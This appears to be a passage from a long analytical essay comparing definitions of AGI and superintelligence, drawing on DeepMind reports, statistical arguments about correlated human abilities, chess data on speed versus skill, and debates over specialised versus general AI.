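*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind report, sets AGI and ASI much further apart. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and it must outperform large groups of human experts as well as individuals. These groups are roughly comparable to the companies and scientific community that Bostrom declined to count as superintelligences in 1998.

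The report sets an unusually concrete standard for ASI. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because the human standard would otherwise keep rising as people got better tools. At the extreme, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task.

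Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a machine is an ASI once a large group of humans can no longer improve its performance by working with it. They rejected this partly because it sets an even higher bar and partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete. Even if humans could add nothing to the thinking, they would still have to direct the machine towards results they found worthwhile.

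Their definitions leave a large gap between AGI and ASI. A machine that worked at the level of a human expert across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would be well above their AGI and well below their ASI. They say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Because they think of intelligence as a continuum, the exact thresholds matter less to them than a big difference between AGI and ASI. They model this continuum with the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

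So the step from AGI to ASI is roughly the step from one ordinary person to an entire research field, which makes it much easier to see ASI as something separate. But the size of the gap depends partly on how the terms are defined, and it would be a good deal smaller if "superintelligence" were applied to the expert-level machine.

Shane Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, also divides AGI into two stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. ASI comes after both, so a machine could compose like a great composer and still not be superintelligent. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years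 after it.

### Median, expert or best

"Human-level" can refer to many different humans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares several companies' definitions. Google's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks. Neither specifies which humans, who could be the best at each task, people picked at random, an average, or all of humanity working together.

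Definitions that specify which humans AI should be compared with differ in their choice. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most professions at least as well as a typical human, from AI that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. However, AI Impacts' guide to "human-level AI" (2014, later updated) reports that two expert surveys used "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

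Some definitions of AGI set a higher bar. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, "full" AGI means performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of a top expert. No single human can do this, but a large group of top experts could together. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition under which AGI must perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". This is the same as the hobbyist definition of ASI, except that it specifies whom the AI must outperform.

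Online critics complain that these definitions set an extreme standard in ordinary-sounding words. "Anything a human can do" sounds like normal ability, but humans include Einstein, so the machine would need to be a genius in every field. People can then describe AGI as human-level and say that AI is nowhere near it, even though almost no human comes close to that standard either. These critics would call a machine AGI if it could handle new problems about as well as an average person, and a weak form of ASI if it matched the best humans at everything.

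Their opponents reply that people have long used "AGI" for something stronger. They argue that most of humanity's great achievements came from people with rare abilities, and that many readers first met the term in warnings about machines that could defeat us. To those readers, a computer with an average human mind falls short of what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who treat superintelligence as a separate step answer that the best-known warnings, including Bostrom's book, were about superintelligence and used that name.

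Gubrud's original definition allowed for both kinds of machine, so the history gives each side some support. But whatever the past usage, it is inaccurate to call a standard "human-level" when nearly all humans would fail to meet it. Anyone who wants to keep the high standard can call it "top-expert level" instead.

A median standard can also exclude most people. Genewein and colleagues equate their median-level AGI with the grid's Competent AGI, but Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge its written English against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI might therefore have to match the median programmer, the median Japanese speaker, and so on for most cognitive tasks. The median person can't program or speak Japanese, and nobody alive would meet the standard if it included many such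 skills.

Requiring a machine to reach the median in everything has a similar effect. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They regard a machine that scores below the sample's median in even one of ten mental faculties, such as memory or attention, as having significant weaknesses. Most people would be below the median in at least one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (a half multiplied by itself ten times) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if the correlation between every pair were 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

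One way around this is to compare the machine with a median person who has trained for each task, perhaps for a month. Many people don't know the rules of chess, but most could learn to play passably, and it seems fair to expect the same of a general intelligence. The comparison then depends more on the ability to learn than on existing knowledge. Ordinary people would pass this test, and so could a machine that was far from ASI.

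### Whether anyone could stop at human level

Even with a fair bar, AI may not stay at human level. AI Impacts points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than people at many of them, and may look "very super-human". Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. They also think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together.

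AGI and ASI can still differ even if an AGI is much better at some tasks than others. Calculators have been better than everyone at arithmetic for decades, but an average mind with a perfect calculator attached would not outperform a research field in virtually every domain. The more superhuman abilities an AGI has, the less sense it makes to call it human-level, but it doesn't meet DeepMind's definition of ASI until it excels in almost every domain.

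Human-level AI can also be distinct from superintelligence even if AI doesn't pause at that level. An aeroplane can climb past 1,000 metres without stopping, and 1,000 metres is still much lower than 10,000. But people can refuse the step to superintelligence only if somebody is able to stop AI from advancing. Some of the routes to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, such as scaling up an AGI, need money and computing power that people could withhold.

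Cost might also leave a gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any price from one that can do it at a person's price. A machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to do one person's work would be human-level in the first sense, but nobody could afford to run thousands of copies. Even so, the high price might not stop builders, who might respond as Good expected, by trying to build a more intelligent machine.

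In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their plan assumes that developers can choose how far above the human level AI goes. If so, developers could also choose not to go above it, although Altman and Brockman don't propose stopping at AGI, and nobody yet knows whether such limits would hold.

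### Whether "AGI" is too vague to use

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term "AGI", which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the differences hardly mattered, and the term was a way to refer to something other than narrow AI. It also seemed possible that AI would progress smoothly from mouse-level to chimp-level to human-level intelligence, and so meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI's abilities became very uneven, and it now meets some people's definitions while falling well short of others'.

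Toner thinks the term "AGI" had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. People still use it without defining it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that two technology executives announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition or a test. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's important effects will depend on its gradual spread through society rather than on sudden breakthroughs.

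Toner is right about the term "AGI" when it is used without a definition, but a stated bar such as "as good as a trained median adult at most non-physical tasks" means the same thing whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Morris and colleagues proposed their levels partly to give people this kind of common language. The argument from ordinary people doesn't depend on the word either, since its conclusion is about general intelligence, which people had long before anyone coined "AGI".

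Uneven progress across abilities is a bigger problem for the idea of a single step. If a machine passes the median human in language years before it does in long-term planning, there may be no single point when people have built an AGI and must decide whether to go on. They would have to decide many times, about one ability after another.

Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful because, although it is as fuzzy as "AGI", it is further away. The term may not stay useful for long. Genewein and colleagues' list of what AI can already do includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. As AI does more work that few or no humans could do while still failing at some ordinary tasks, people will start to disagree about whether it is superintelligent, as they now disagree about whether it is AGI.

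Toner advises naming the milestone that matters and saying why, for example the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, also called for clearer milestones in a post that rejected the claim that we already have AGI. A company that promised to build AGI but not superintelligence would need to be at least as specific, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had kept its promise.

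## The view that a machine with every human ability is already superintelligent

Some writers conclude that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, or nearly. No person has every human ability, so a machine that had them all would outdo any individual in its range of abilities. These writers also argue that a mind on a computer could run faster than a brain, hold more in memory and exist in many copies, so even thinking of ordinary human quality might produce superhuman results.

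### Humans as specialists

Yampolskiy (2021) makes the most radical argument from breadth in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, where he argues that humans are not general intelligences at all. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A tester asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things either. People use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, but a machine at the human level would fall short of what people expect from general intelligence.

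Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans therefore aren't general if something else can learn even one task that they can't. He lists several such tasks that narrow AI could already do, including estimating a person's face from their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in random order. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Some simple neural networks, however, learn just as well from scrambled pixels as from ordinary ones.

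Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI is at most equal to AGI, and that AGI is equal to superintelligence. He bases the second claim on three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom described: a mind like ours but faster, a large group of minds working together, and a mind that can do what humans can't. An AGI could be all three, so Yampolskiy sees no difference between AGI and superintelligence.

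This follows from his definition, but few people who talk about AGI mean anything so demanding. A machine that matched every human expert in every field would not meet it if some other machine could learn one thing that it couldn't. Yampolskiy accepts that an AGI limited to human subjects and human capacity would be human-level AI, which is what most people now call AGI. His proof doesn't show that this machine is superintelligent. He also says that his definitions settle the debate over how fast AGI would turn into superintelligence, in favour of a sudden jump. But the definitions don't reduce the engineering work. They only move those years of work from the stage between AGI and ASI to the stage between human-level AI and AGI.

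Another of Yampolskiy's arguments works better because it doesn't need tasks that no human can do. One person can learn only a small part of what humanity can do, and people can't copy their skills directly to each other. Programmers could, in theory, put all those skills into one machine. The AI systems of 2020 could between them translate hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. Yampolskiy thought a single agent with all their abilities would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

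### A team of experts in one machine

Keep the Future Human, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes a "full" AGI that has the range of a large team of top experts and also exceeds any individual's abilities. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of, including scientists, engineers, chief executives and writers, combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. In a research hospital, such an AGI could keep up with every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, manage clinical trials and schedule staff, doing each job at least as well as the hospital's best specialist. Aguirre calls it "super-human" but reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms experts collectively.

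Aguirre's machine performs at expert level. A machine that is only average at everything gains much less from its breadth. Few people would be above the median in all of ten modes of thought if the modes were unrelated, but many more would be if the modes were correlated, as human abilities tend to be.

*The number of exceptional people*, by the psychologist Gignac, uses measured correlations between intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. According to a forum summary of the paper, the three correlations were −0.03, 0.07 and 0.42, and 16.3 percent of people would be above average on all three traits. If the traits were unrelated, the figure would be 12.5 percent. However, two of these are personality traits, and mental abilities are generally more closely related to each other than these three traits are.

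*Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) gives an exact formula for the share of people who are above the median in all of n abilities, when the abilities follow bell curves and every pair has the same correlation, r. The share is the average of Φ(x√(r/(1−r)))ⁿ, where x is a random number from a standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the proportion of that curve below z. The formula comes from writing each ability as the sum of a part common to all the abilities and a part of its own.

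When r is 0.5, the two parts count equally and the answer doesn't need calculus. A person is above the median in an ability if that ability's own part is greater than the common part with its sign reversed. A person is above the median in all ten abilities if the reversed common part is the lowest of eleven random numbers from the same curve. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest, so this is true of one person in eleven. The same method gives results for stricter standards.

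| Correlation between abilities | Above the median in all ten | In the top tenth in all ten | In the top hundredth in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 14 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 106,000 |

Dividing thought into more modes changes this less if people's abilities in those modes are correlated. With thirty unrelated modes, about one person in a billion would be above the median in all of them, but with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, one in 31 would be. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that for correlations above 0.5, the share falls roughly as a power of the number of abilities, instead of halving with each new one as it does when they are unrelated.

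On these figures, hundreds of millions of people are above the median in all ten modes. A machine at the median in everything would be worse than each of them at every kind of thinking, so breadth alone doesn't make it superhuman. Tens of thousands of people might even be in the top hundredth in all ten, though bell curves are least reliable at the extremes.

The argument from breadth is much stronger when it is about trained skills. Nobody is at once a heart surgeon, a tax lawyer, a concert pianist and a fluent speaker of 100 languages, mainly because each skill takes years to learn. How talent is distributed has little to do with it. Yampolskiy suggests that we could prove a task to be beyond humans by showing that it would take longer to learn than 120 years, a generous estimate of a human lifespan. Fifty professions at five years each would take 250 years, so by this test no human could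 learn them all, even though many people could learn any one of them.

A machine with all of those skills would be more capable overall than any individual, but it might not be better than the best surgeon at surgery or the best lawyer at tax. Genewein and colleagues were willing to call such a machine a form of superintelligence. But universities and large hospitals already have much of its range of skills, so it would need some further advantage to outperform organisations too.

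### Speed, memory and copies

Its hardware could provide that advantage. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and that a computer can speed up thinking by taking each step faster or by taking many steps at once. Its working memory can also be far larger than a person's. Engineers can copy an AI with everything it has learned, so only one machine has to be trained, and the copies can share what each of them learns afterwards. These advantages all grow as computers improve. If the growth of the last decade continued for another, people could run ten billion copies of an AI, more than the world's population, for every copy they can run today.

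Running many fast copies of an expert-level machine might be enough to meet even DeepMind's standard for ASI, which is to outdo in one year what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. Twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 years of work in ten years. Two thousand copies of the machine, each running at 100 times human speed, would do the same amount in one. Together they would match a whole research field, though none would be cleverer than a human expert at anything. Aguirre's minimum picture of superintelligence also has many AGIs running at 100 times human speed, but each is much more capable than the top expert.

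The same calculation is much weaker support for calling a machine of median ability superintelligent. Average people would get a lot of ordinary work done in two hundred thousand years, but we have no reason to expect that they would produce quantum mechanics. Even for experts, the calculation counts 100 years of thought from one mind as equal to a year from each of 100 minds.

More memory may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people build simple, abstract models of the world because they can only take in and pass on information slowly. A machine that can take in everything may not need such models and may never learn to form them. Training AI on human writing seems to give it some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether that is enough.

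### A slow master against a fast amateur

In the HTM Forum's argument about the fast rat, a sceptic doubted that thinking 100 times as fast would let a mediocre chess player beat a master. Chess is a good test of this because Elo ratings measure players' strength and games have strict time limits.

In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, the computer scientist Regan (2025) puts a good club player at 1600 on this scale and a master at 2200. If they play at the same speed, the master should score about 98 points out of 100, according to the conversion table of FIDE, the international chess federation. Regan also found that, compared with a game in which each player has 150 minutes for 60 moves, people play about 240 points worse with 25 minutes and 575 points worse with five minutes, give or take 25 points.

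A master with five minutes plays at about 1625, and a club player with 150 minutes plays at 1600. Having thirty times as long almost makes up for the difference in skill, so extra time helps more than the sceptic's example suggests.

But the sceptic's master had normal time to think. Suppose that was the usual 150 minutes and the club player had 100 times as long, or 250 hours. This is far outside the range Regan measured, so the result depends on how the trend continues. Each doubling of time added about 144 rating points between five and 25 minutes, but only about 93 between 25 and 150. If each further doubling also added 93, the extra time would add about 620 points and the club player would catch up. If the gain per doubling kept shrinking at the same rate, the extra time would add about 290. The club player's rating would then be about 1890, and the master would still score about 86%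 of the points.

Shrinking gains seem more likely, because they also appear in other data. In some tournaments on the chess site Lichess, players can choose to give up half their time. *Fair time handicaps*, a post on the site, estimates from tens of thousands of games that this is equivalent to losing 293 rating points in a one-minute game, 168 in a three-minute game and 155 in a five-minute game.

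In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues looked at two common positions, with more than 12,000 moves by different players in each. In one, the move that looked best at first glance was the best, and players with more time did no better. In the other, finding the best move took calculation, and players with more time chose better moves, but the improvement levelled off after an initial rise.

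In that second position, weaker players gained the most from extra time. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that extra time reduced blunders by a greater proportion for higher-rated players. Both can be true because weaker players make more mistakes, so a smaller proportional reduction can still remove more of them. But if strong players generally make better use of their time, the estimate of 290 points is probably too generous to the club player.

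Chess programs show a similar pattern. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the developers of Stockfish, reports matches between two copies of the program, one of which had eight times as long to think as the other. When the copy with less time had about a minute per game, the other copy won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five, an advantage of 218 rating points. When the copy with less time had ten seconds, the advantage was about 390 points.

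The developers also played an old version, Stockfish 14, against a newer and better one, Stockfish 17. To play as well as the new version, the old one needed about six times as much time in ten-second games and 16 times as much in one-minute games. Extra speed could make up for worse judgement, but longer games required more of it. This supports the sceptic, because a machine that ran 100 times faster than a person would usually compete with people who had plenty of time to think.

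Still, a machine running at 100 times our speed could fit ten years of chess practice into about five weeks, and might then no longer be a mediocre player. This works only for skills it can practise at its own speed, and a faster mind can't make a clinical trial finish sooner. Practice also may not be enough, since some people remain mediocre at chess after decades of it.

### When extra copies help

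Running more copies can help nearly as much as running faster, at least when the copies work closely together. In the one-minute Stockfish games, using eight processors instead of one added 179 points, about 82 percent of the gain from allowing eight times as much time. But the processors were all contributing to a single search, which is easier than getting eight minds to agree.

How much separate copies help depends a lot on how easy it is to recognise a good answer. Among a thousand copies of a club chess player, one might propose the move a master would choose, but somebody would still have to recognise it. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof. If one copy of an AI has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem and the copies' attempts are independent, 300 copies have a 95 percent chance that at least one will succeed, and nobody needs better judgement to find the proof that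 works. In practice, copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, so reaching 95 percent would take more than 300.

The AI results of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. Companies now let models do far more computation before they answer, by producing long chains of reasoning, trying many approaches or working in teams. Genewein and colleagues list results that took a lot of money and computing power, including faster methods for multiplying matrices, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. In all of these cases, computers could do much of the checking.

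The list is good evidence that a large amount of computation can produce work that few people could do, or that nobody could do in the same time. It doesn't separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of better models, so we can't use it to estimate how much a hundredfold increase in computation would help a machine of fixed ability. We also can't assume that the gains would be as large in work that is hard to check, such as deciding which scientific questions are worth asking or how to run a country.

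### Superintelligence without aiming at it

If AGI means a machine at expert level in everything, then it brings superintelligence with it in a weak sense. Its owner could run thousands of copies at high speed and get more done than any individual, and in some fields more than a large organisation. The builders would need more computers but no separate project to make it superintelligent, even if AI never improved its own design.

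A machine with every human ability would not necessarily be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires it to be far better than humans in virtually every domain. The chess results suggest that speed is a poor substitute for judgement once everyone has enough time, and running more copies of the machine helps least when nobody can tell which copy is right. The machine could also have human abilities to a greater degree without being Yampolskiy's third form of superintelligence, a mind that does what humans can't.

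High costs might delay even the weak sort, since nobody could afford many copies of a machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to run, as in AI Impacts' example. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year if chips and software kept improving at recent rates. That machine would then cost about ten million dollars a year after five years, and less than 10,000 dollars after ten. They add that more advanced AI may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the savings.

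If AGI means only a machine of median human ability, no number of copies would amount to a superintelligence. The copies would form a very large and very fast workforce of ordinary ability, which could transform an economy. To get the work of a research field from them, the builders would have to make the machine itself better, either by improving it themselves or by having it use its extra time to learn.

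## The view that superhuman ability, not human-level AGI, is the right target

If AI can do its most valuable work only above the human level, builders may ask why human-level AI should be a goal at all. Some researchers think it shouldn't, because they want machines far better than people at particular kinds of work, even if no single machine can do everything. Several companies want a machine better than people at nearly everything, and treat AGI as a stage on the way or hardly mention it.

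### Whether humans are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal because the human mind, the usual model for AGI, isn't general. Yann LeCun is one of the four co-authors, and Yampolskiy borrowed LeCun's thought experiment about a baby's optic nerve to make a similar point.

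People who call humans general may mean that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Other people mean that humans can train for any task, even if nobody can do them all. The researchers reply that people learn well only in the areas evolution prepared them for. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player in history, yet a programmer can fairly easily write a program that beats him. The researchers argue that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

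The chess example shows that machines can beat humans at a task, which is different from humans being unable to do it. A mind that can learn chess, plumbing and tax law to a useful standard has wide coverage even if some machine beats it at each one. Echolocation, another of the paper's examples, is closer to a real gap in human ability, but some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes.

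Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success in every computable environment. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

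Neither standard is much use for comparing minds. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s would be general too, and nobody wants to solve most possible problems. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or a no to every set. Nearly all of these assignments are as patternless as a million coin tosses. The only way to learn one is to memorise it, and being unable to do that doesn't make a mind narrow in any sense that matters.

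The paper's mathematical argument has a similar weakness. It relies on the 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of learning or searching beats any other on average over all possible problems. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every possible problem, but it gives patternless problems the same weight as the rest. A method that exploits patterns does better on problems that have them and worse on problems that lack them, and people rarely meet the second kind. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a machine with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread its effort over infinitely many. This argument assumes that learning one task never helps with another, and it doesn't apply to a machine meant only for the finite range of things people do.

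### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. They reject the popular ones. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because these describe something as general that isn't. They think no AI could meet definitions that cover everything computable. They also think nobody could test a definition based on what AI can already do, such as OpenAI's, because testers would have to keep adding tasks forever.

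In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. An SAI doesn't have to master all human tasks at once. They expect it to specialise, and say that the AI that folds our proteins should be different from the one that folds our laundry.

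The SAI definition requires the ability to "exceed" people at "any task humans can do", though it sounds more modest than ASI. Unlike the hobbyist definition, it requires the machine to be able to *learn* to beat people at everything, not to do so already. If its owner could copy an SAI and train each copy for a different job, the copies would together outperform people at everything. Each trained copy would be a specialist, but the learning system behind them would be more general than any person.

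Speed of learning is easier to measure than a list of every ability, but the result depends on the unit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, overtook Stockfish after about four hours of learning chess. It did so by playing millions of games against itself, more than any grandmaster could play in a lifetime. It therefore learned much faster than people if we count hours, but much more slowly if we count games. The rat supporters' complaint about MuZero was also about the number of games. Testers would also have to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't say which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

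Goldfeder and colleagues also prefer systems that learn a compact model of the world and use it to plan. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and LeCun has argued that their errors build up. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens has a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ of containing no errors. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. But the formula treats errors as independent, and an answer with an error in it can still come out right if the model notices and corrects it. Language models now do this, and they finish software projects that take far more than 10,000 tokens.

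### General models against specialists

AlphaFold is the best example in favour of specialisation. DeepMind built it for a single scientific task, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues also point to negative transfer, in which training a model on several tasks makes it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for the same capacity.

However, general models have often beaten specialised ones. In 2023, Microsoft researchers used careful prompting to get GPT-4, a general language model, to correctly answer 90 percent of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had answered about 87 percent correctly. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model further in programming and gave it hand-designed strategies for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It finished around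 the middle of the field. OpenAI's later model o3 earned a gold-medal score on the same problems without those strategies. But o3 was also a stronger model, so we can't credit the whole improvement to generality.

An experiment with robots suggests when breadth helps. In 2023, a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50 percent more often than the laboratory's own method. Where data was plentiful, the same model did no better than a specialist, but a much larger model did better. At least in this case, the disadvantage of breadth came from the model being too small, which builders can fix.

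Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods making good use of computing power tend to beat those built on human expertise. They argue that the lesson reduces the need for expert knowledge but not the benefit of specializing. In their view, as computing power grows, builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

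They also point out that some general models send each query to a few of their many internal parts, and they count this as specialisation. That makes their claim hard to test, because they could say that any general model that won had specialised internally. If internal specialisation counts, the claim also gives builders no reason to avoid general models. And the parts may not be specialists in the ordinary sense. The developers of Mixtral, a model of this type, checked which parts handled which texts and found no obvious division by subject.

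So far, general models have done best at work that draws on language and broad knowledge, where learning one task helps with the next. Most of what they learn doesn't help with problems like protein folding and chess, where specialized models have done best. A team that only wants better predictions of protein structures therefore doesn't need AGI. A machine that reads the literature, chooses an experiment and explains the results does need breadth, though it might use AlphaFold to predict the structures.

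### Kelly's argument about many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *WIRED*, doubted that anyone could build a machine better than people in every mode of thought. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. We have many measures for many kinds of thinking, and each mind combines those kinds differently. Kelly expected AI to beat us at many kinds of thinking, "but no one entity will do all we do better".

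We can still compare some minds even though intelligence probably has many dimensions. If one student gets higher marks than another in every subject, the first has done better, however we weight the subjects. The hobbyist definition of ASI requires AI to be better than humans at every kind of thinking, so it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. But we can't rank two minds that are each better at something, such as a person and a squirrel, or a person and a machine with uneven abilities.

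Kelly also argues that because designers face trade-offs, a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialized machine, as a Swiss army knife does. The best evidence for this comes from physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun us, lift more and cut more precisely, but Kelly noted that no single machine could beat an average person at everything the person does.

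However, even if there is a trade-off between abilities, a general machine could be worse than the best specialist at every task and still be better than people at all of them. That would be impossible only if people were already close to the limit in some kind of thinking. Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?", but people turned out not to be at the maximum in chess or Go. The brain also has to run on very little power, while a large data centre can use millions of times as much, so a builder can tolerate a lot of inefficiency. Likewise, Goldfeder and colleagues show at most that generalists do worse than specialists, which leaves open whether they would do worse than people.

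Software is also easier to combine than physical tools, because a computer can store thousands of programs and run whichever one suits the task. If engineers had a superhuman program for every mode of thought, a machine containing them all would be about as good as each program at its own mode. It would still need a way to handle problems that require several modes at once, such as negotiating a contract in a foreign language. Developing that could be hard and expensive, which is a good reason to expect machines with uneven abilities first, but it doesn't show that ASI can't be built.

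### Companies that aim at superintelligence

The case for aiming directly at ASI starts from Good's view that a machine of ordinary ability would be poor value. The best human experts have failed to solve many of the problems people care about most, such as ageing and cancer, so a machine that only matches people might fail too.

Human ability can also be the wrong thing to train for. In 2017, DeepMind compared a Go network trained to copy expert players with one that learned only by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting expert moves, but the second soon played much better. A team whose target was human play would have kept the weaker network. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about systems that learn from clear objectives. Such training is harder to use where a computer can't score the result.

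Companies that say they are building superintelligence don't all mean the same thing by it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" without defining the term or mentioning AGI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He described a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know much yet but could become a programmer or a doctor. This is close to SAI, although Sutskever calls it superintelligence.

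Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2025 letter that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He said it would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work centrally. He didn't specify in the letter how capable it would have to be. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has used "superintelligence" for something much more extreme. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". An assistant that helps someone plan a career wouldn't have to be nearly that capable.

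Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced in November 2025 that the company was working towards "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and rejected the idea of an unbounded, highly autonomous entity. One of his examples was medical superintelligence, which would diagnose and plan treatment better than doctors. In Morris and colleagues' grid, such a system might be superhuman narrow AI rather than ASI, so Microsoft's aim is closer to Goldfeder and colleagues' than to Bostrom's definition.

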